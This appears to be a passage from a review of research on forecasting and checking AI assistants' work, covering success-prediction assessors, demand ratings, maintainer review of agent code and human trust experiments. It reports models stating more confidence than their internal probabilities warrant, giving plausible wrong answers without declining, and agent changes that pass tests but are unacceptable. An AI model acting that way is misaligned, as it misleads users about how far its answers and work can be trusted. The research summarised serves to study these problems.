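Each pair of system and assessor gets a score for coverage. The user rejects the questions with the lowest forecasts of success until the error rate on the rest falls to 20, 10 or 5 per cent, and the score is the share of questions that remains. In an illustration by Pacchiardi and colleagues, a system that is right half the time scores higher than one that is right 66 per cent of the time, because its assessor is much more accurate (a Brier score of 0.03 against 0.13).

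Real assessors fell far short of that. Most did about as well as chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The best pairs kept a good share of questions at a 20 per cent error rate, but that share dropped sharply at 10 per cent and was close to zero below 5 per cent.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an assessor's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.7. If the model answers 75 per cent of questions correctly, as the best one here did, the user can keep about 82 per cent of the questions at an error rate of 20 per cent, 24 per cent at an error rate of 10 per cent, and 3 per cent at an error rate of 5 per cent. A weak assessor can reject enough failures to lower the error rate from 25 per cent to 20, but it cannot identify a large group of questions that the model will almost always answer correctly.

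The researchers also tried the assessors on 5,761 problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that none of the assessors had trained on. Coverage was lower and calibration worse. The best pairs on familiar questions were not the best on the new ones, so a user could not rely on results from familiar questions to choose an assessor for new work.

When one of the best assessors predicted whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would answer questions correctly, the failures it had most confidently predicted as successes were mostly on short questions that looked straightforward. The successes it had least expected were on very long questions, many about law or engineering. For example, it gave GPT-4o a 35 per cent chance on a question about a Detroit shop owner who carried his takings to a Canadian bank without reporting them, and GPT-4o got it right. Length and subject had some predictive value,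 but they did not capture what made the short questions hard.

### Rating what a question demands

An assessor might predict better if it were given information about what a question requires as well as the question's wording. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating these requirements. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

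The researchers used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on the scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. They called the rated collection ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"). A nineteenth number recorded how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by chance. The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to turn the 19 numbers into a probability of success for each of 15 language models.

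They compared this assessor with two others that used the text of the questions. One used embeddings, and the other was a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives the average AUROC across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate models. The researchers left whole tasks out of the training data for the "new tasks" results and whole benchmarks for the "new benchmarks" results.

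| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Text embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model matched the demand ratings, but it needed 300 hours of training on a graphics processor for each language model, while the ratings needed four seconds on a laptop chip. The ratings' advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, the embeddings were slightly worse than chance on average, and for GPT-4o their AUROC was 0.40, so a user would have done better by reversing the embeddings' ranking. The ratings also gave the best-calibrated forecasts, with an average error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

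The next table shows the coverage that these AUROCs give under the bell curves used above, for an assistant that is right half the time. It also includes the best assessors in *PredictaBoard*, which had an AUROC of 0.70.

| AUROC | Coverage at 20% error | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 21% | 4% |
| 0.81 | 35% | 14% |
| 0.84 | 42% | 21% |

If an assistant gets half its tasks right and its user accepts one error in ten, the best assessor would let the user hand over about a fifth of familiar tasks, but only 4 per cent of the tasks in a new benchmark. These figures depend on the assumed shape of the curves, but any realistic shape would show a steep fall.

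Some weaker models were easier to predict than the strongest ones. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1, which answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make strong models fail reliably. They also think that gaps in the training data and mistakes in the automatic grading lowered the scores. If they are right about the shortage, an assessor would need harder questions to learn where a newer model fails.

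Some of the predictive power probably comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. In the version of the study published in *Nature*, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model got 90.5 per cent of GSM8K right. Typical questions from OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, demand about 4 and sometimes 5, and it got 13.3 per cent right.

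Knowing only which of these two sets a question came from is enough for an AUROC of 0.89 on an equal mixture of them, even though it doesn't help rank the olympiad problems against each other. This may be why the ratings did so much better than the assessors in *PredictaBoard*, which had to rank questions within a single benchmark. Demand ratings should help users more when their tasks range from trivial to very hard than when the tasks all look equally hard.

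### Matching a workplace task to a capability profile

Few workplaces have thousands of past tasks with rated demands and known results. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) therefore asked employees what their work requires. The analysis covers 410 people in six fields, from warehousing to programming. Each chose the five activities most important to their job. For each activity, they designed an imaginary robot helper by picking the five capabilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them.

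The researchers separately estimated the capabilities of six models from Google and OpenAI, using results on about 19,500 benchmark questions with demand ratings. They then combined the two by the formula

log suitability = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

where each w is a capability's share of the 100 points and each c is the logarithm of the model's estimated level. This is equivalent to a weighted geometric mean of the levels.

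Averaged over the six models, the estimates were 5.59 for semantic memory (general knowledge), 4.08 for social cognition, 4.02 for language, 1.99 for action planning and 0.29 for object permanence, which here means keeping track of things out of view. Take two tasks with invented weights. Answering a customer's complaint gets 40 points for language, 30 for social cognition and 30 for semantic memory. Rearranging a storeroom on paper gets 50 for action planning, 30 for semantic memory and 20 for object permanence. The complaint scores

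0.4 × 4.02 + 0.3 × 4.08 + 0.3 × 5.59 ≈ 4.5

and the storeroom

0.5 × 1.99 + 0.3 × 5.59 + 0.2 × 0.29 ≈ 2.7.

A manager would try the assistant on complaints first. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at planning than the other five models, with an estimate of 4.25, and using that figure in the second sum raises the storeroom's score to 3.9. The capability estimates need updating with every new model, but the weights stay valid as long as the work stays the same.

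How far the storeroom falls behind depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness. The formula has a setting for this, and the table shows the log scores for three choices of that setting.

| How capabilities combine | Complaint | Storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths offset weaknesses (arithmetic mean) | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Partial offset (geometric mean, the default) | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| The weakest capability decides | 4.0 | 0.3 |

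General knowledge makes the storeroom task look almost as suitable as the complaint task under one assumption, but poor tracking of objects rules it out under another. Nobody has yet tested which assumption fits real tasks. Prunty and colleagues tested their method on 20 simulated agents, and it ranked pairs of agents correctly by suitability 90 per cent of the time. But those agents followed the method's own assumptions, so the test shows only that the method can work when its assumptions hold.

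The score is also not a probability of success. The employees rated how important a capability is to an activity, not how much of it the activity demands, so tidying a drawer and reorganising a warehouse could get the same weights and score. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the score to choose which tasks to try in a pilot. The score cannot replace the pilot or predict which of fifty complaints the assistant will answer badly.

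### How little one result tells about the next

A pilot on one task may be a poor guide to performance on another, even in the same subject. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested this on 31 tables of data on subjects such as finance, medicine and transport. They hid one column of a table, gave a model up to 1,000 rows as text, and asked for the probability of a particular value in the hidden column. By hiding different columns, they made 316 prediction tasks. The models were "zero-shot", meaning they saw no examples with the right answer.

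AUROC here measures performance on the task itself, meaning how well the model's probabilities separate rows that have the value from rows that lack it. GPT-4o mini's median AUROC was 0.72, but it scored above 0.9 on some tasks and below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, on others. Many tables contained tasks of both kinds.

Differences between tables explained only 19 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o mini's results and 13 per cent of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's. The rest was within tables. A hospital that had confirmed that a model could predict one column of its records would therefore have learned little about how well it would predict another.

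Part of this variation arises because some columns are hard to predict by any method. Ren and colleagues divided each model's score by that of XGBoost, a conventional program trained on the correct answers. On this measure, differences between tables explained about half of the variation, so the models were stronger in some subjects than in others. But users need to know whether the predictions are good enough, however hard the column is to predict.

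The model's own estimates of how well it would do were comparatively unreliable. The researchers gave it a description of the table and the target, and asked it to predict its own AUROC, rate its skill from 1 to 5 or give a confidence between 0 and 1. The pattern of its actual predictions was more informative, even without correct answers to compare them with. One common failure is to give nearly the same probability for every row, which shows that the model has found nothing to tell the rows apart. A user can check for this before paying to have data labelled. Ren and colleagues suggest using such signs to screen out unpromising tasks, but not as a substitute for labelled tests when the stakes are high.

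Predictions close to 0 or 1 were more often correct than the rest on tasks the model did well, but could be no safer on tasks it did badly. The AUROC for picking out the correct predictions ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 across tasks, rising with the model's skill. Selective use therefore worked best on tasks the model already did well, where it was least necessary.

### Work that passes its tests

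Checking an AI assistant's work afterwards avoids the need to predict whether it will be right, provided the check measures what the user wants. This works best for software, because tests can run in seconds and their results do not depend on how convincing the code looks. But tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to specify.

METR compared test results with human review in August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' own tests on 38 per cent of them. Reviewers found none of its work ready to merge into the projects. Common faults were missing tests or documentation and poor code quality. METR estimated that the work that had passed would still take 20 to 30 minutes to fix, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

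A larger METR study followed in March 2026. Maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs used in Barkan and colleagues' forecasting experiment. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. This figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they also rejected some human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so current agents given a round of feedback may do better.

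A test that lets through so much unacceptable work still saves some time. Suppose that 60 of 100 outputs pass, 30 of those are acceptable, and none of the other 40 are. In the worked example with a 15-minute check, a user who reviews every output and redoes the unacceptable ones by hand spends an average of 57 minutes per task, compared with 60 without the assistant. Reviewing only the outputs that pass lowers the average to 51 minutes. If the unacceptable outputs that pass take 20 minutes to fix instead of an hour to redo, the average falls to 39. Most of the saving comes from these quicker fixes, which are possible because work that passes its tests is usually close to acceptable.

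The number of rejected changes that count as errors depends on the user. Missing documentation hardly matters in a script that someone will run once and delete, but it matters in a program that others will maintain for years. For the script, running the tests may be nearly all the checking worth doing.

A formal proof gives much stronger assurance, because a proof checker examines every step. But it confirms only the statement somebody wrote down. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but does not require it to keep every entry, a program that returns an empty list satisfies it.

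### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A second AI can review work that has no tests or formal specification. Its usefulness depends on which errors it misses. In the worked example, even with a free and instant reviewer that catches 80 per cent of errors and never rejects good work, the average is still 84 minutes per task, compared with 60 by hand.

Adding a second reviewer that also catches 80 per cent of errors might solve this, depending on which errors it misses. If the two miss errors independently, only 4 per cent get past both, and the average falls to 41 minutes. If the second misses exactly the errors that the first missed, the average stays at 84 minutes. To break even, the second must catch at least 45 per cent of the errors the first missed, which are likely to be harder to spot.

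Comparing two models' answers has a similar weakness. Suppose each model gets half of a set of four-option questions right, and the user accepts an answer only when both models give it.

- If their failures are independent, both are right on 25 questions out of 100, and they choose the same wrong option on about 8. The user accepts 33 answers, of which 75 per cent are right.
- If they fail on the same questions but choose wrong options at random, the user accepts about 67 answers, and again 75 per cent are right.
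- If they fail on the same questions in the same way, the user accepts all 100, and the comparison has achieved nothing.

Failing on the same questions therefore does harm only when the mistakes are also the same. In itself, it even doubles coverage here. Two models that learned from the same faulty web page could easily make the same mistake, and a model that misreads a request could easily repeat its mistake in the tests it writes for its own code.

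The evidence on this is indirect. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different companies, did well and badly on largely the same tables. One model's results accounted for about half of the variation in the other's (an R² of 0.497, or a correlation of 0.7). Each model's results were more closely related to the other's than to those of XGBoost, so columns that are harder for every method don't fully explain the shared pattern.

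Prunty and colleagues found something similar in their six newer models. Some were more capable than others, but nearly all were strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and reasoning about objects. A manager who asked one of these models to check another's storeroom plan would be relying on two models that are both weak at this kind of work. Both studies show that models struggle with the same kinds of work, but neither shows how often they make the same individual mistake, which determines how often one model's review would catch another's mistakes.

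The risk of this is greatest when a model reviews its own output. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, instructing reviewers to search for bugs lowered their confidence but left them little better than chance at telling good repairs from bad. Before relying on an AI reviewer, a user could test it on known errors made by the assistant it will check. The share of those errors it catches is k in the cost formula. Its success rate on a general benchmark can't be used for k, because that average includes many errors the assistant would never make.

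### What a system that may abstain cannot do

Ideally, an assistant would answer only when it is right and say "don't know" otherwise, so nobody would need to check it. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and able to reason at human level all at once. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may abstain, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

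The proof adapts Gödel's and Turing's arguments about the limits of mathematics and computation. Let A be a system that judges whether programs always finish. A program G takes two inputs, a program P and a transcript of A at work. G checks whether the transcript is genuine and ends with A concluding that P always finishes. If not, G stops. If so, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different result from P's.

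If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it only runs programs that A has correctly judged to finish. But if A judged that G itself finishes, someone could give G its own code and the transcript of that judgement. G would then run itself on those same inputs and return something different from its own result, which is impossible. So A can never confirm that G finishes, even though anyone who trusts A can prove it with the short argument above.

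Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, where the task is to find a series of moves to a goal or show that none exists, and for deciding whether a network has a route between two points. For any network size, there is a network with a short proof that no route exists, but the system must answer "don't know" on it unless it runs for almost as many steps as the network's size. Teaching the system the answer to its problem case does not help, because the improved system has a new one.

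The result still holds under a weaker standard than perfect accuracy. Suppose the system outputs probabilities that need only be within 25 percentage points of the truth whenever it does not abstain. If the system always finishes running, there is still a program on which it must always abstain, even though that program provably halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

This theorem has very little bearing on ordinary work. The proof constructs particular problems that refer to the system being judged, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting ones. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a system never errs and also answers everything that a person could prove. It sets no limit on coverage, so an assistant could satisfy it while abstaining on only one task in a billion. It therefore does not explain why the assessors in *PredictaBoard*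 lost nearly all their coverage at error rates below 5 per cent on ordinary exam questions.

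## Experiments on users: can people tell which answers to trust?

When no automatic check can settle whether an output is right, the user has to judge, either by forecasting beforehand whether the assistant will succeed or by looking for errors afterwards. These are separate abilities. Someone who can't predict whether an assistant will unscramble a certain anagram can easily check its answer. A manager may know from experience that an assistant translates well into Polish but be unable to find a mistake in a Polish contract. In the cost formula, the user's skill at forecasting determines how accurate their estimate of c is, and their skill at finding errors determines k, the share of errors that a check catches.

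### Forecasting from a single answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing one of a language model's answers changes people's predictions about another. Online survey workers first estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The 18,972 judgements cover 79 kinds of task, from law and economics exams to puzzles that involve tracking football players as they swap positions.

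Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change them. They also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when someone would revise an estimate. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a predictor based only on whether the first answer was right, so people's inferences follow a pattern. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimates after 46 per cent of wrong answers and 32 per cent of right ones.

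Vafa and colleagues give a mathematical example of how such inferences can make a better model worse in practice. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B correctly answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails every question on single-variable calculus, which students learn first. B is therefore at least as good as A on every question. A user who tries A will see that it can do only arithmetic and will use it only for that. A user who sees B solve an advanced problem may assume it can do all mathematics.

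Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind and checks none of the answers. With A, they get 100 right answers and do the other 200 questions by hand, which takes 200W. With B, they give B all 300 questions and get 100 wrong answers, which lose them 100L. B is therefore worse if an undetected error loses more than twice the time a question takes by hand, and better if it loses less, even though the user misjudges B.

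The paper also proves a general version. If one model gets right everything that another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, some pattern of human choices will make the weaker model do better in use. This proves only that such a reversal is possible, so the researchers looked for one in practice by scoring eight models on how well people's expectations matched each model's results. The table shows three of them, and higher scores are better.

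| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7B) | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models for a user who relies on a model when 50 per cent confident that it will answer correctly, and lowest for a user who requires 99 per cent confidence. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

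The reversal is much smaller than that conclusion suggests. The score is higher when people are confident in right answers and doubtful about wrong ones. At the 99 per cent threshold, wrong answers get 99 times the weight of right ones, so the score almost exactly equals people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. Judging by the figures, people would be about 62 per cent confident on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong and 61 per cent on those Alpaca gets wrong. The number of questions each model gets wrong has almost no effect on the score. These confidence levels are also BERT's estimates for 500 sampled pairs of questions, and nobody in the study decided what to use a model for.

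The individual failures are more persuasive. After Llama 2 calculated an economic quantity correctly, people thought it more likely to answer a plain arithmetic question correctly, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also worked out one football player's final position but failed a nearly identical puzzle about another team.

### Expectations borrowed from people

Such inferences mostly work when applied to people. Someone who can solve hard problems in a subject can usually solve the easy ones, so their mistakes are mostly on the harder problems. People facing a task beyond their ability also tend to hesitate, ask for help or decline.

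Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply the same reasoning to AI. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for people, but whether it solved a problem was unrelated to how hard the problem was for people. Participants who forecast its results wrongly expected it to do worse on the problems people find hard. Their forecasts fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of participants forecasting another person's results. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

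This habit can also make people trust a good system too little. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a chatbot that answers questions about raising children. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on baby food are equally useless, but only the first is a mistake that a person might make. Belief in the chatbot's ability fell 80 per cent more among parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake than among the others, and 39 per cent of them chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the others. The chatbot was highly accurate, so many of those who declined were giving up good advice.

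People seem to project their preferences onto AI, as well as what they find difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make for a user. Their predictions were closer to the choices people make than to GPT-4o's.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared human expectations with the results of 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, answering questions about cities and science, and doing practical jobs such as rearranging a conference timetable. One group of people judged how hard the questions were, and a second group judged whether the models' answers were right.

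Models did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, so expected difficulty was a useful guide on average. But it did not identify questions that were safe to leave to a model, because models that solved very hard questions still failed some very simple ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60 per cent even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

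This seems to contradict the finding that how hard a mathematics problem is for people had no bearing on whether ChatGPT solved it. The likely explanation is that the range of difficulty differed. Almost any measure of difficulty will separate a two-digit sum from a 100-digit one, but school mathematics problems are much closer in difficulty. If so, human difficulty is a poorer guide for a user choosing between tasks that are about equally hard.

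As models improved, they also gave users fewer signs that they could not answer a question. Early models often produced text that was obviously not an answer. Models later trained to follow instructions gave plausible wrong answers instead. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question, and Zhou and colleagues found that models generally did not decline more often as questions became harder.

All these models are old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment or the one by Vafa and colleagues on models from 2025 or 2026. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues released examples with the *Nature* paper that show the same problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models from 2024, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the problems are. Some newer research suggests that experts, at least, can usefully predict which questions models will get right. In *SciPredict*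 (2026), models predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. They were more accurate on the questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy.

Expert ratings probably still miss much of what makes a task hard for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a simple statistical probe can predict success on mathematics and programming tasks from a model's internal activity before it starts to answer. The difficulty the probe detects differs systematically from human judgements of difficulty. Users can't see that internal activity, so they must rely on what the model writes.

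### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probability the model assigned to its chosen option as its internal confidence. For trivia questions, they used P(True), the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the internal confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

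| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice | Trivia |
| Success rate | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| AUROC of internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC of readers' estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Readers overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant is right half the time and a reader keeps the half of its answers they trust most. Under the bell curves used earlier for assessors, the readers' AUROC of 0.59 means that 56 per cent of the kept answers are right. Ranking the answers by the model's internal confidence, which has an AUROC of 0.75, raises that to 68 per cent. The researchers chose questions from across the range of internal confidence, so both figures might be lower for questions with less varied confidence.

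In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

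Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than their internal probabilities warrant. Developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so the explanation may simply be the text that best fits that choice.

The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the judgements where the wording a participant saw happened to match, such as "not sure" for an answer with low internal confidence. In these judgements, participants' estimates were better calibrated than with the default explanations and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for better separation was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and moderate for PaLM 2.

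Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matched wording did not raise their success rate, even though it improved their judgement of the model. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with the model's 39 per cent on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only users who can do something about it, such as look it up, ask a colleague or do the work by hand, and the experiment offered none of these options.

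### How many errors do reviewers catch?

People who work with automated aids tend to give them more weight than they deserve, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error this bias produces. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when a doctor drops a correct diagnosis because a program suggests another. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

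*EduPanel* (2026), which describes a system of three AI agents that grades teaching videos, directly measured how well experts detect errors. The developers planted wrong grades among correct ones and asked experts how far they agreed with each. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct grades. Their AUROC was 0.77, well above that of the readers in the quiz experiments. They caught 29 per cent of errors that were off by two points, 41 per cent of those off by three and 55 per cent of those off by four.

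In the worked example, a 15-minute check with these detection and false-alarm rates would bring the average time per task to almost 200 minutes, compared with 60 by hand. The grading experts were less exposed to wrong grades than this suggests, because they had their own ratings of the videos and rarely changed them. Even when they failed to object to a wrong grade, they usually did not adopt it.

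Pathologists also mostly kept to their own judgement in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave an estimate, saw an AI's, and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. In 38 of those 67, they had been right at first and the AI was wrong, so changing sides did more harm than good. The 38 cases are 7 per cent of all assessments, but the share would be higher among only those in which the AI was wrong. Those mistaken changes were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 assessments each, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

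An assistant can also make its user worse at finding errors in other people's work. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices inspected software requirements for signs of poor quality. Those who used ChatGPT detected these signs less accurately and were not significantly faster or slower. ChatGPT did not significantly affect how accurately they classified the problems. Novices who used ChatGPT for their first inspection also learned less from that inspection.

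Human review can work much better than this for clinical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. If both figures refer to the same errors, the reviewers removed about 88 per cent of them. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said, so a wrong drug name may stand out. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page draws attention to them.

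### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as an assistant improves, even if they remain equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones. With the same bell curves as before, a reviewer with an AUROC of 0.77, like the experts who checked EduPanel, would catch about 70 per cent of errors when half of the outputs are wrong, but only about 6 per cent when one in ten is wrong. This assumes that the reviewer rejects an output only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. The share falls when errors are rarer because the reviewer starts out much more confident that each output is right.

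This reviewer misses about 15 errors in every 100 outputs when the assistant is right half of the time, and about 9 when it is right 90 per cent of the time. The more accurate assistant makes a fifth as many errors, but the number the reviewer misses falls by little more than a third.

A reviewer who minds missed errors more than wasted effort should reject more outputs. In the worked example, missing an error loses 540 minutes more than catching it, and a false alarm wastes 60 minutes on redoing good work. When one output in ten is wrong, these stakes exactly offset the rarity of errors, so the reviewer should still reject enough outputs to catch 70 per cent of the errors. They would then also reject about 30 per cent of the good outputs. Few people would keep this up for long, because roughly four out of five of the tasks they redid would already have been right.

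Reviewers may also pay less attention when they rarely find an error, which would lower the AUROC itself. None of the detection experiments above compares reviewers at different error rates, so the size of either effect for AI assistants is uncertain.

### Making errors easier to catch

Easier checking has the most support, both in theory and in experiments. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they reduce this when checking the output is easy compared with solving the task alone. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this. People rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to a wide range of anagrams, which are simple to verify, but often did in the other subjects, even on questions they considered easy. In the cost formula, a change that makes checking easier, such as linking a summary to the exact passages it relies on, can both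 lower v and raise k.

People also rely less on an AI if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. This works for quick judgements, such as reading a scan, but not for a two-hour programming task, because the AI can't save users time on work they have already done. It doesn't fully protect users either, since the 38 pathology cases all came from experts who had first given their own estimate.

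Showing users a model's confidence can help only to the extent that it separates right answers from wrong ones. The internal probabilities in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues separated them fairly well. The confidence that current models state in words is often less useful. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, stated high confidence in nearly all its answers to research questions, so a confidence label would barely help readers tell which answers were right.

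People predict an AI's performance better when it seems less human. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose 60 times between a person and an AI, and showed them the result after each choice. People succeeded on 78 per cent of the easy mathematics problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66 per cent of both. The best policy was therefore to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. One group saw an AI with a name and a typewriter effect, and the other saw a neutral "black box". In a final decision covering 10 easy and 10 hard problems, 55 per cent of the first group and 73 per cent of the second chose the best policy, while 34 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second used the AI for everything.

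Results improved less than behaviour changed. The best policy averages 14.4 right answers out of 20, and using the AI for everything averages 13.2. The researchers also chose the success rates to make over-use as likely as possible. Still, the experiment shows that a third of people can misjudge where an AI is useful even after dozens of choices with immediate feedback, and that a simple change in presentation can more than halve that share.

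### From quiz questions to professional work

Most of the foresight experiments, and those on explanations, used online workers and short questions with one right answer. These participants knew little about the subjects, could not look anything up and had little to lose from a mistake. They are a reasonable stand-in for people who ask an assistant about an unfamiliar subject and accept the reply. The experiments probably understate what professionals can do in their own field, where they know what a good result looks like and can test it. However, participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the model's answers on it.

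Professionals' detection rates varied between experiments. Reviewers of medical notes removed most of the errors, while the experts who checked EduPanel caught fewer than half. No experiment here gave the same outputs to novices and professionals, so the differences may come from the tasks as much as from the people. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment in which good AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate, because the radiologists gave them the wrong weight. They also cite one in which consultants became less productive after misjudging whether a task was within GPT-4's abilities.

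Professionals also differ in how soon they learn of their mistakes. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within minutes, which is close to the immediate feedback in the 60-choice experiment. A lawyer who misses a faulty clause may not find out for years, if ever, and will meanwhile count that output as a success when deciding what to give the assistant next.

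## Controlled studies of work that count checking time

Randomised trials of real work can show whether using an assistant leaves people better off, while experiments with quiz questions can show only how well people judge its answers. Researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get the assistant, then compare how long the work takes and how good it is. The measured time includes writing the request, waiting, checking the output, repairing it and sometimes throwing it away, so nobody has to estimate each part separately. Random assignment also avoids a common bias that arises when people choose which tasks to give the assistant. They pick the ones they expect it to do well, so comparing their assisted and unassisted work partly compares easy tasks with hard ones.

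Completion time alone can mislead, because a worker who accepts a wrong output without checking it finishes sooner. The error affects the trial's results only if someone grades the work, or if the work must pass inspection and the trial counts repair time.

### Consultants inside and outside the "jagged frontier"

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), first released in September 2023, is the source of the phrase "jagged frontier". It reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7 per cent of the firm's consultants at their level. The consultants each did a first task without AI and were then randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it.

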